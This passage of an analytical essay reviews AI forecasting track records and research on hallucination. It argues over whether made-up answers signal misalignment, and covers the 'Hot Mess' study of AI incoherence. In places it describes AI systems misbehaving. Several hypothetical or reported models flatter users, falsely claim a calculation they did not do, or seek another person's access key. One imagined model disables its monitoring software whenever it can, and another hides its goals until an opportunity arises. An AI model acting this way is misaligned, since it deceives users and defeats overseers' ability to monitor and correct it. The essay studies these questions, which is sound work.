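Alexander does not think the dull explanations are false, and he can't say people were wrong to stay calm each time. Chess did turn out to need less general intelligence than people had assumed. But that lesson should apply to machines' failures as well as their successes. Someone who decides after 1997 that chess is a poor test of intelligence should also stop treating a machine's bad chess as evidence that it is stupid. Likewise, a model's failure to recall a court case can't prove much about its wider abilities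 if its success at mathematics proves nothing about them.

Sceptics complain in turn about broken promises. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) describes a pattern in which people who profit from excitement about AI promise very fast progress, then resort to "quiet goalpost-moving" once the date has passed. One example is the prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would write 90% of code, which became a claim about code at Anthropic after the deadline passed. Another is Elon Musk's prediction of AGI within a year, which he has repeated for several years running.

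AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five prominent predictions by August 2026 and marked four as missed. The misses included Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Geoffrey Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists because AI would soon outdo them. The only correct prediction was that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad.

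The ledger's success rate of one in five seems to contradict Todd's finding that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. The results differ partly because a prediction that comes true six months late is a complete miss on the ledger but a small error for Todd. The ledger also selects the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are probably not the most careful ones. Todd's measure is more useful for deciding when to prepare for something, and the ledger's is fairer to anyone who acted on the promised date.

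Some people do revise their views publicly. According to *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025), François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI reasoning tests and is known for deflating AI hype, had shortened his forecasts by September 2025 because researchers had made big progress on what he considered the major obstacles. Naming an obstacle in advance makes it much harder to explain away the result, whether or not the obstacle is overcome.

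### How much the record can support

Eighteen months is a short period, and progress happened to be rapid during it. If progress had slowed in 2025, the people who took a middle position would have looked more sensible than those who extrapolated the trend.

The forecasts were also not independent. Results on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, the Olympiad and the Millennium problem all depend on the same improvement in checkable reasoning, so anyone who underestimated that improvement would probably get all four wrong. If the errors in ten forecasts have a correlation of 0.7 between each pair, the ten together provide as much evidence of a general bias towards caution as roughly 1.4 independent forecasts (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.7)). Todd's table may therefore record one or two large surprises instead of five.

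The choice of questions also favours AI. Cotra notes that she picked her milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI. Vague, messy work is harder to turn into a forecasting question, and present errors seem to hold systems back most in that kind of work.

None of these scorecards tests forecasts of catastrophe. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast long-term risks to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers, on subjects such as AI benchmarks and renewable energy. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall, so this record gives no reason to trust one group over the other about extinction.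 Even if one group had been clearly more accurate, skill at predicting test scores might not carry over to events that have never happened.

Waiting a few years will not settle the question either. Suppose one person gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe within 75 years and another gives 0.1%, and both assume a constant yearly risk. The chance of three years without a catastrophe is 99.6% under the first estimate and over 99.99% under the second. The likelihood ratio is about 0.996, so three years without a catastrophe should barely change either person's estimate.

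## The view that made-up answers are an early form of misalignment

Forecasts of AI progress mostly predict what systems will be able to do. Made-up answers may also be evidence about whether training gets systems to do what their developers want. If training doesn't do this, that affects how likely advanced AI is to cause serious harm much more than how soon it could.

### What training reinforces and what the user wants

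In *Don’t hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?*, Yudkowsky and Soares observe that a lawyer drafting a brief never stops to admit that he doesn't know the case law. An invented citation therefore looks more like part of a real brief than an honest admission does, so training on text prediction favours the invention.

Telling the model to say "I don't know" may not help. On this view, the model then writes like a lawyer who would admit to not knowing a precedent. But that lawyer still knows the precedents, and so never has any ignorance to admit.

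The argument from a faulty brief to a catastrophe depends on the more general claim that a model does what training rewarded, even where that differs from what people want. The two mostly coincide. The difference does little harm when the result is an invented precedent, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect such differences to have "huge consequences" in smarter systems, which could do much more that people don't want.

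Their example of the brief doesn't support this last step well, because greater ability would probably close the gap. The best imitation of a good brief cites real cases, and a model that could recall or look up every precedent would write one. The argument depends on gaps that would remain in more capable models. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest one when they say that training for user satisfaction failed to stop hallucinations and also led models to flatter users, sometimes "to the point of psychosis". Flattery is a better example because a more capable model could be better at it.

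### Why a model can learn from true text and still state falsehoods

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, mostly researchers at OpenAI, is the best-known mathematical account of hallucination. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. They set out to explain why a model would make up answers like these even if its training text contained no mistakes.

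Their first step connects producing statements with judging them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are randomly chosen errors, and the task is to sort one from the other. Any language model can take this test, because it gives every statement a probability. A statement counts as valid if its probability is above a cut-off, which is 1 divided by the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

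*g* ≥ 2*m* − *v*/*w* − *δ*

Here *g* is the share of the model's own statements that are false, and *m* is the share of test statements it sorts wrongly. *v* and *w* are the numbers of possible valid and false statements. The last term, *δ*, is the gap between how often the model produces statements above the cut-off and how often the training text contains them. It is usually small after the first stage of training, because that stage trains the model to match the frequencies in the text.

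Suppose a model has learned nothing about one person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the cut-off is 1/364. Each date's probability falls just below it, so the model classifies every date as false. Its only mistake is the true date, which makes up half the test, so *m* is 0.5. Since *δ* is 0 here, the formula gives a false-statement rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A random guess among 365 dates is also wrong 99.7% of the time.

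The theorem is useful because it covers any kind of statement and any design of model, including obvious cases such as a model that can't state birthdays it has no way of recognising. It also means that decades of research on why programs misclassify things can help explain why language models make things up.

Kalai and colleagues next estimate how many facts a model cannot learn, using an idea of Alan Turing's. In a sample from a large population, the share of observations that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, the text must leave out many other birthdays. A model that has been through only the first stage of training should then give false answers to at least about 20% of birthday questions. It could say "I don't know" instead, but it has learned to state dates about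 as often as people do, and biographies and obituaries usually include them.

This explains why models rarely get national capitals wrong, since those appear in the training text many times. It explains made-up references less well. In a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that models have often invented books and articles, even though real ones are usually mentioned in many places, such as publishers' sites and CVs. They suggest that a neural network may store a list of titles less well than a database does. *Varghese*, the invented court case that is the most famous hallucination, is more like an invented reference than a wrong birthday, so the argument about facts seen once probably explains it less well too.

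### Why guessing survives later training

The theorem only guarantees errors in a model that still matches its training text, and later training moves models away from that text. Kalai and colleagues therefore need another explanation for why hallucinations persist, and they blame the tests that developers use to compare models.

Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave only a little. On the SimpleQA test, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors. But o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy, so a company choosing between them on accuracy alone would pick o4-mini despite its additional errors.

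A penalty for wrong answers changes the best strategy. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. Under ordinary grading, a guess has an expected score of 0.6 and abstaining scores 0, so the model should guess. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the expected score of a guess is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. With a penalty of *L*, the model should answer only if its chance of being right is above *L* / (1 + *L*), which is 75% for a penalty of 3.

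| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −5.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| **Answer only above** | **0%** | **50%** | **75%** | **90%** |

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how the answer will be used. A wrong guess at what an acronym stands for does little harm, while a wrong figure for how many people a lift can carry could kill someone. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose that tests state the penalty in each question, so that a model can guess only when the penalty is low.

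This part of their account supports Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. OpenAI's published guidance ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but the industry's main tests give no answer and a wrong answer the same score. Kalai and colleagues wrote in 2025 that "most evaluations are not aligned." Developers have spent years improving their models' scores on these tests.

### Telling models what a mistake costs

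If models guess only because tests reward it, they should guess less when told that mistakes carry a heavy penalty. Kalai and colleagues tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9, all four still scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.

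The researchers also tested a simple remedy, which was to have a model answer each question twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. This reduced false answers, but it also lowered Gemini 3 Pro's ordinary accuracy from 71% to 61%. When the question stated a penalty of 1, the remedy raised the model's average score from 0.46 to 0.55. A company that judged its models by accuracy would therefore have rejected the remedy, even though it made this model more trustworthy.

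Smaller models hardly respond to the size of the penalty. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The prompt told them to answer only if they had at least a 75% chance of being right, and they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points.

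Moon then showed each model its own answer, along with the probability that it was right, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The models no longer had to estimate their own chances, but the required confidence still had very little effect on their choices. So misjudging what they knew was not these models' only problem. Some larger models did much better on this part of the test, and the frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to penalties, so the finding may not apply to the best current systems.

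Other experiments suggest that models have useful information about their own uncertainty but use it badly. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) asked models to state their confidence and to answer or abstain under various penalties. According to Moon's summary, how often the models abstained barely changed with the penalty, and applying a simple rule to their stated confidence produced better decisions than the models made. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the confidence of Google's Gemma 3 27B closely tracked its error rate and predicted when it would abstain. Without instructions about how sure to be, it became more likely to abstain than answer only when its confidence fell below about 39%. By the formula above, that is the right policy if a wrong answer loses about 0.63 points, a penalty far too low for medicine or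 law.

The tests partly support the incentive account. Ordinary grading clearly marks models down for a remedy that works, but the models don't behave like exam candidates who weigh the risk of each guess. The results fit better with a habit of answering, which a change of wording can stop but the stakes barely affect. This is closer to Yudkowsky and Soares's description of an acquired tendency than to calculated bluffing.

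### What happens inside a model that lacks the answer

Shah and colleagues would count a false answer as a mistake unless the model detected the problem and answered anyway. Researchers can look for signs of this in the model's internal activity.

An early and influential study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarises the findings. The model declines to answer by default, because a group of internal signals that leads it to reply that it lacks information is active unless something suppresses it. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates a "known entity" signal, which suppresses this default, so the model answers. A question about an unknown "Michael Batkin" doesn't activate that signal, so the model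 declines. When the researchers artificially switched on the "known" signal for Batkin, the model answered that he played chess.

The same thing can happen without interference if the model recognises a name but has learned nothing else about the person. Recognising the name is enough to suppress the default, so the model has to produce an answer. This is a failure to detect ignorance, so it counts as a mistake on Shah and colleagues' definition. The model's behaviour is harder to excuse in another case, where it was asked for the cosine of a large number and sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of. This suggests that the model did no calculation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers' method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, even for short prompts.

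A more recent study, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026), found a much wider gap between internal signals and behaviour. Brzezinka asked four Polish models, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, about famous athletes, obscure real ones and invented ones. A simple measure of how concentrated a model's internal activity was, taken before the model wrote anything, usually distinguished famous names from invented ones. It ranked a random pair of one famous and one invented name correctly at least 94% of the time in every model. The results were similar for cities, writers and musicians.

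Yet in 2,520 responses about athletes, two-thirds of them about people who were obscure or didn't exist, the models refused only twice and hedged only once.

A researcher's ability to read a signal in these models doesn't prove that the models use it, or that they knew they were inventing things. They may never have learned to decline to answer when a name is unfamiliar. Anthropic credits Claude's refusals to training against hallucination. If the Polish models had little training of that kind, their makers failed to direct them to act on a useful signal, which is very different from deceit.

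Brzezinka also found that familiarity is different from knowing the answer. The smallest model separated famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, but under a strict standard there was not one of the 42 famous athletes about whom it answered correctly every time. The largest model did so for 19. Within the famous group, the measure of internal activity did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Asking the same question five times and checking whether the answers agreed worked better. Ignorance is a good part of the explanation for these questions, because the models recognised the name but still had no dependable sign that the details were wrong.

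### Wrong answers from models that have the facts

Models make some errors even though they can state the relevant facts. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 short biographies that each fitted two similar scientists until a final fact ruled one out. They asked models from four companies, without web access, to pick the scientist described, and separately asked about the facts needed to decide. The models chose wrongly 2.5% to 37% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. In many of these cases, they had answered the separate questions correctly.

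The suggested cause is that a common association overrides the detail that matters. For example, a model may choose Einstein over Enrico Fermi for a description that says the physicist did *not* formulate special relativity, because so much text links Einstein with that theory. Models made similar errors in everyday choices. Many recommend walking to a car wash 50 metres away, because people usually walk such short distances, even though the car has to get there too. On 500 questions of this sort, Gemini made 18 mistakes, GPT 44, Claude 81 and DeepSeek 182.

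Hu and colleagues call this "inference misalignment", but they mean a mismatch between the answer the prompt supports and the one that past text makes likely. People fall for trick questions in the same way without wanting to mislead anyone. The study is good evidence that more knowledge wouldn't prevent every hallucination, but much weaker evidence that models have the wrong aim.

A test of honesty has to compare a model's answers with what it otherwise treats as true. The MASK benchmark, built by Ren and colleagues in 2025, uses neutral questions to establish a model's belief, then puts the model in a situation that gives it a reason to answer differently, such as speaking for a company with an embarrassing secret. A model that gives the right answer in the neutral setting but denies it under pressure is dishonest, even though it counts as accurate. Sincerely repeating a common misconception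 is inaccurate but not dishonest. The larger models in the study were more accurate but no more honest.

Most made-up answers are neither honest nor dishonest in this sense. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai, it had no stable belief about the date for its answers to contradict. But it had been told to answer only if it knew, and it answered with unjustified confidence. That is closer to bluffing than to lying, and a benchmark about lies won't measure it.

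### Whether an error needs an aim behind it

Many people reserve "misalignment" for systems that pursue something their developers didn't intend, and a model can invent a birthday without pursuing anything. The theorem of Kalai and colleagues strengthens this objection because it predicts false statements from any model that closely matches its training text, even one without anything that deserves to be called a goal. If made-up answers are almost certain whether or not future systems will have unwanted goals, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the answers provide almost no evidence about those goals.

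Yudkowsky and Soares anticipate this. They don't insist that the model has any motive, only that training left it with a disposition nobody intended.

This reply keeps the word "misalignment" but weakens the argument. A system that will invent a citation unless someone adds a line to the prompt is very different from one that works against its developers and resists correction. To argue from the first to the second, Yudkowsky and Soares need the further premise that companies will train later systems to pursue long-term goals, using methods that give them no more control over those goals than present methods give them over dispositions. Hallucination is some evidence for the second half of that premise, because companies wanted models to admit ignorance and for years their methods produced models that usually didn't.

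### Whether better models outgrow the problem

More capable models tend to score higher on tests of truthfulness, which suggests that hallucination is a lack of ability that progress will fix. Brzezinka's results fit this well, since the models described more athletes correctly with every increase in size. If a fault disappears as systems become more capable, it shouldn't become more dangerous in a very capable one.

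The weakness of this objection is that a model can score higher on most such tests by learning more facts. It then has fewer occasions to make up an answer, even if it is just as likely to do so when it lacks the fact. Claude Fable 5.2 is an example, since it has learned much more than earlier models but still tends to guess. The MASK results also support this. Kalai and colleagues add that greater ability will never bring accuracy to 100%, because some questions have no available answer, such as the birthday of someone who has never made it public.

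A stronger objection is that some leading models now rarely make things up. Gemini 4 Carbon's very low hallucination rate suggests that hallucination is an ordinary engineering problem that companies can solve when they try. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also says that hallucinations are not inevitable. Changing how developers score answers in training seems to help. Moon cites a 2025 study by Mohamadi and colleagues that trained several models, each with a different penalty for wrong answers. At high penalties, these models did better than a model whose answers the researchers filtered afterwards by confidence.

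Because of this, Yudkowsky and Soares's mid-2025 claim that other kinds of training failed in practice to fix hallucinations is out of date. They could still reply that this fault was unusually easy to find and fix, since anyone can look up a birthday and thousands of users reported the errors. If companies took years to correct a visible fault that cost them money, they may do worse with one that is hard to check, such as leaving inconvenient evidence out of a long research report.

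A fix may also work only under the conditions used in training. Moon trained a small model, OLMo 3 7B, to answer or abstain according to its estimated chance of being right. With a required confidence of 75%, it answered only 1% of questions. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" before each question, it answered more than 90%. The same training worked better on another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and companies have much more data and computing power. But the result is a good reason to test whether a low hallucination rate holds under many wordings before treating the problem as solved.

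The engineering objection is right about made-up answers, which developers can evidently reduce a great deal. But it doesn't show whether the same methods would correct less visible faults, which is the question that matters for advanced AI.

### Whether reducing made-up answers reduces other faults

If hallucination comes from a broader tendency to give people what they seem to want, a change that reduces hallucination should also reduce flattery and compliance with harmful requests. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported evidence of such a link. In each of six language models, it identified a set of neurons (small computing units) whose activity predicted whether an answer to a trivia question would be false. Each set made up less than 0.1% of the model's neurons. Predictions based on these neurons were right 70% to 84% of the time, compared with 56% to 68% for the same number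 of randomly chosen neurons.

When the researchers then increased the activity of these neurons, models generally became more likely to accept a false premise (such as that cats have feathers), to give up a correct answer when a user objected, and to follow harmful instructions. Reducing the activity generally had the opposite effects. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons carry a general tendency towards "over-compliance", and that hallucination is one result of it. The misalignment view depends on a common cause of this kind.

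Later studies have made the finding look less secure. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) switched off similar neurons in three models, and the hallucination rate changed by only 0.2 percentage points, a change that chance could explain. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, confirmed that such neurons predict false answers. But switching them off in Gemma 3 4B lowered its accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%. Most of them also behaved very much like neurons the method hadn't selected, so they are probably not a special site of hallucination.

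Neither study repeated the tests of flattery and harmful compliance, so the most important claim has not been independently tested. Even if later tests confirm it, greatly amplifying part of a network may disturb the model in ways that have little to do with how it normally works. Gao and colleagues suggest this is why compliance sometimes fell at intermediate settings.

A training experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could train several copies of a model identically, except that half would be penalised for wrong factual answers. They would then test all the copies on behaviour the penalty didn't cover, such as whether an agent reports that it has read only part of a collection of files, and whether it stops when it lacks permission or looks for someone else's access key, as the agent at PocketOS did. The tests would also need to include harmless requests that a good assistant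 should carry out, because otherwise a model that had only learned to decline more often would seem better behaved than it was.

If the other faults became less common along with the made-up answers, hallucination would look like part of a wider misalignment, and Yudkowsky and Soares would be right about what kind of fault it is. That would also be encouraging, since developers could reduce several dangerous tendencies by working on one that is easy to measure. If only the made-up answers became less common, a low hallucination rate would be no reassurance about the other faults. The worst outcome would be a model that made fewer errors that its graders could catch but more that they couldn't. That would be much stronger evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's fear than invented court cases are.

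## The view that unreliable AI is itself the danger

An AI system can do harm without great ability or an unwanted aim if people put it in charge of something important and it gets things wrong. On this view, today's errors are themselves the danger, so they don't suggest that dangerous AI is far off. Yudkowsky and Soares instead fear highly capable systems whose behaviour differs from what people want.

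### Mediocre AI with a lot of access

Gary Marcus made this argument in his 2023 essay *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*. He didn't expect language models to lead to superintelligence, and worried more about what he called MAI risk, the risk from "mediocre AI" that makes mistakes but has many users and access to other systems. He argued that power matters more than intelligence, since "a single idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world". At the time, a start-up called Adept had just raised $350 million to let language models operate almost any software.

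Much of the essay is about criminals who might use language models for fraud, propaganda or terrorism. Fewer errors would make accidents rarer but would also make the models more useful to criminals.

Marcus has since become more alarmed. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026), he writes that the trouble with current machines is that they are "too unreliable", not that they are "too smart", and that people are rapidly giving them too much power. He thinks humanity is too resilient for AI to wipe out, but he sees a real risk of catastrophe, for instance through AI-designed pathogens or attacks on infrastructure. He wants companies to stop building, or at least deploying, untrustworthy AI until they can make it reliable. In October he warned that AI would cost lives and that self-regulation was not enough, as Moriarty reported in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology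 could lead to deaths* (2026).

If companies can't make language models reliable, Marcus wants them to return to deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input. He says no search engine or route planner has ever unexpectedly hacked a website. But a route planner has no means of hacking anything, so the comparison supports limiting what AI can access at least as much as it supports determinism. Deterministic software can also be consistently wrong. For example, a route planner that lists a bridge as higher than it is would keep routing lorries under it that are too tall to fit.

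In *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (2026), Marcus also lists harms that have little to do with unreliability, such as fake pornography, phishing and surveillance. These are mostly cases of AI doing what its users wanted, so they support his view that AI does a lot of damage, but not his view that unreliability is the main problem.

If Marcus is right, AI that stopped making mistakes would be much safer. Yudkowsky and Soares think reliability may be the last thing a dangerous system lacks, in which case the same improvement could bring a disaster closer. Marcus partly allows for this. He has long described language models as a "dress rehearsal" for technology that may be even harder to control, and in December 2025 he told an audience that "you can't really align them", according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025).

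### False statements in official and professional work

One of the best-documented cases of an AI error in official work involves the police in Birmingham, England. On November 6, 2025, the football club Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv with no Maccabi supporters present, because a local safety advisory group had advised against giving them tickets. West Midlands Police had recommended this, partly because of disorder when Maccabi played in Amsterdam a year earlier.

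In a written report for the group's meeting on October 24, the police stated that Maccabi's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham in November 2023, but no such match took place. Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary, writes in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* that an interviewee from the force traced the claim to a search using Microsoft's Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination". Some of the material in the police report had not gone through the force's intelligence structure, and the commander responsible for intelligence did not help prepare it.

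The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told Cooke and a parliamentary committee that the force had not used AI for the report. He then wrote to MPs admitting that the false claim came from Copilot, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*. On January 14 the home secretary said she no longer had confidence in him (UnHerd, 2026), and he stepped down that month.

In August 2026 the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) announced that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC had not yet decided whether anyone had a case to answer.

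AI played a smaller part in the ban than some accounts suggest. The OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the ban to false information from Copilot. But the safety group decided on the ban on October 16, eight days before it considered the written report. The group did use that report to reconsider the ban, and Cooke thinks the commanders already had the report's inaccuracies in mind when they recommended the ban.

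Cooke lists seven other inaccuracies in the report, none of which he attributes to AI. For example, the police wrote that Maccabi fans had thrown "innocent members of the public into the river". Dutch police told Cooke that the only person thrown into the water was a Maccabi supporter, apparently by members of a pro-Palestinian group. Cooke concludes that confirmation bias influenced the force's assessment. The report would still have been seriously misleading without Copilot. The case is better evidence that a careless organisation will let AI errors through than that AI caused a bad decision.

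The invented testimony in the New Mexico murder appeal was a more central failure. The lawyer, Stephen Aarons, relied on ChatGPT's account of the trial even though he already had the transcript and could have found the mistake by comparing the two.

People who know about the problem miss such errors too. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes how Benj Edwards, a reporter who covered AI, lost his job for publishing AI-invented quotes in a story about a rogue AI agent. The New York Times found several made-up or misattributed quotes in *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI reshapes reality.

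Axios also suggests why people fail to catch AI errors. In a March 2026 paper, researchers found that service workers neglected to check AI-generated material mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. In a Harvard study, when consultants challenged answers they believed were wrong, the model responded with flattery and other persuasion techniques. People also see less reason to check AI the more often it is right.

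In all these cases, people still made the final decision. But the IOPC is investigating a senior detective in Derbyshire who allegedly used Copilot to make decisions in criminal cases, according to TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026).

### Consistent errors and random errors

An AI system in charge of something important can fail consistently, as it would if it pursued the wrong goal, or differently each time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a study from an Anthropic fellowship programme, measured which kind of failure is more common and how that changes as tasks get longer and models get bigger.

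They gave each model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance measures how much the results scatter around that average. Incoherence is variance divided by error. It is 0 if the model fails in the same way every time and 1 if its failures have no consistent direction.

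Suppose two models each write a program many times, and every version has to pass ten tests. Both models fail two tests on every attempt, but the first always fails the same two, while the second fails a random two each time. On one of the scales Hägele and colleagues use, a pass counts as 1, a fail counts as 0, and the error is the average squared difference between each test's score and 1.

The first model's average result is 0 on two tests and 1 on the other eight, so its bias² is 2/10, or 0.2, and its variance is 0. The second model passes each test 80% of the time, so its average result is 0.8 on every test. That is 0.2 short of perfect, so its bias² is 0.2², or 0.04, and its variance is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16.

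| Model | Tests failed per attempt | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same two tests | 2 of 10 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0% |
| Fails a random two tests | 2 of 10 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 80% |

An ordinary benchmark would give the two models the same score. Someone who understood the first model's fault could plan around it, but nobody could predict where the second would go wrong next.

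Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as a model improves and its results vary less. If bias² falls from 0.10 to 0.01 and variance falls from 0.10 to 0.04, the total error drops from 0.20 to 0.05, but incoherence rises from 50% to 80%.

### What the experiments found

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, usually taking at least 30 samples for each question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real software bugs for agents to fix, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. Sonnet 4 answered one of the safety questions differently almost every time.

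Across all the tasks, the models' errors were less consistent on questions where they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions need more reasoning, so difficulty alone might explain this. To check, the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than usual were less consistent than shorter ones but about as accurate.

When the researchers allowed models more reasoning, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Incoherence was greatest when a model happened to reason for an unusually long time on a given question.

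Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on questions of every difficulty. Their remaining errors also became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose, though the results were very noisy.

The researchers also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical surface, which gave the models something like a goal. As the models got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. In effect, they learned where the lowest point was sooner than they learned to move towards it steadily.

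Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In a summary for general readers, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but "gets distracted reading French poetry", and the plant melts down. They argue that random deviations build up over a long series of actions unless something corrects them.

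Averaging several attempts is one possible correction. When the researchers averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each science question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias did not change. A plant operator could use this method for advice, but not for actions such as opening a valve, because repeated actions can't be averaged.

Their conclusion doesn't hold when developers train a model towards the wrong target, because better training then makes the model pursue that target more consistently. Hägele and colleagues worry that this kind of bias would dominate as models become more capable. Their findings therefore aren't evidence against the fear that training rewards the wrong thing, as it does when tests reward guessing.

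### Whether these tests can reveal a goal

A multiple-choice science question gives a model little opportunity to pursue a goal of its own. Hägele and colleagues needed tasks with clear right answers because bias is defined relative to a target. They acknowledge that this limits what they can conclude about hidden or open-ended goals. On the open-ended safety questions, they could measure how much the answers varied but not whether the answers leaned in a harmful direction.

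Whether errors look random or systematic can also depend on what is scored. DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, but it gave three different wrong dates. The dates were highly inconsistent, but the model made the same mistake each time by answering at all.

The forum user RobertM makes several other objections in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. He argues that the small models in the bowl experiment failed because they lacked ability, so their errors provide almost no evidence about what a superintelligent system would tend to do. He also argues that larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. For example, the errors of Google's Gemma 3 models became more consistent with size on four of five groups of questions.

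One of the study's authors defended the extrapolation in the comments on RobertM's post. He argued that measurements of small systems have often predicted the performance of much larger ones, and said he trusts them more than thought experiments. That is a good reason to measure small systems, but extrapolating from them requires a clear trend. He cited two of three experimental settings in which more intelligent systems made less consistent errors. These were the bowl experiment and a survey in which some people ranked machines, animals and organisations by intelligence and others ranked them by coherence. The survey measures people's impressions, so the evidence that incoherence grows with ability is weak.

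The link with longer reasoning is stronger, but its cause is also in doubt. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* suggests that the link may come from the questions rather than the models. A short argument may make only one or two of the possible answers seem plausible, while a long one can be found for almost any of them. Longer attempts would then end in more varied answers.

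RobertM's most important objection is that a small but consistent error could still be the dangerous one. He imagines a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million, and asks why its high incoherence should reassure anyone. The author replies that this would be "a much better position to be in", because the model would not pursue the same unwanted goal over time or across copies.

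This reply works if the bias is spread thinly over everything the model does, but not if it is concentrated in a rare situation. Suppose a model does 10,000 kinds of task and fails at random 1% of the time on 9,999 of them. On the last, it can disable the software that monitors it, and it always fails by doing so. Using the same scoring as before, the variance adds up to about 99 and the bias² to about 2, so incoherence is about 98% even though the model disables its monitor whenever it can.

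The author also argued that a model secretly pursuing its own goals would show up as bias, because it would consistently produce an outcome nobody wanted. But a test would reveal that bias only if it included a situation in which the model acts on those goals. A model that behaved well until such an opportunity arose would show no unusual bias on physics questions.

Greater ability can also make up for inconsistency, so a very capable but incoherent system could still outmatch a well-organised opponent. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* describes a suggestion by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the study's authors, that a system's effective ability is roughly its total ability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. With invented numbers, a system with an ability of 1,000 that applies 10% of it coherently has an effective ability of 100, while one with an ability of 50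 that applies 90% has an effective ability of 45.

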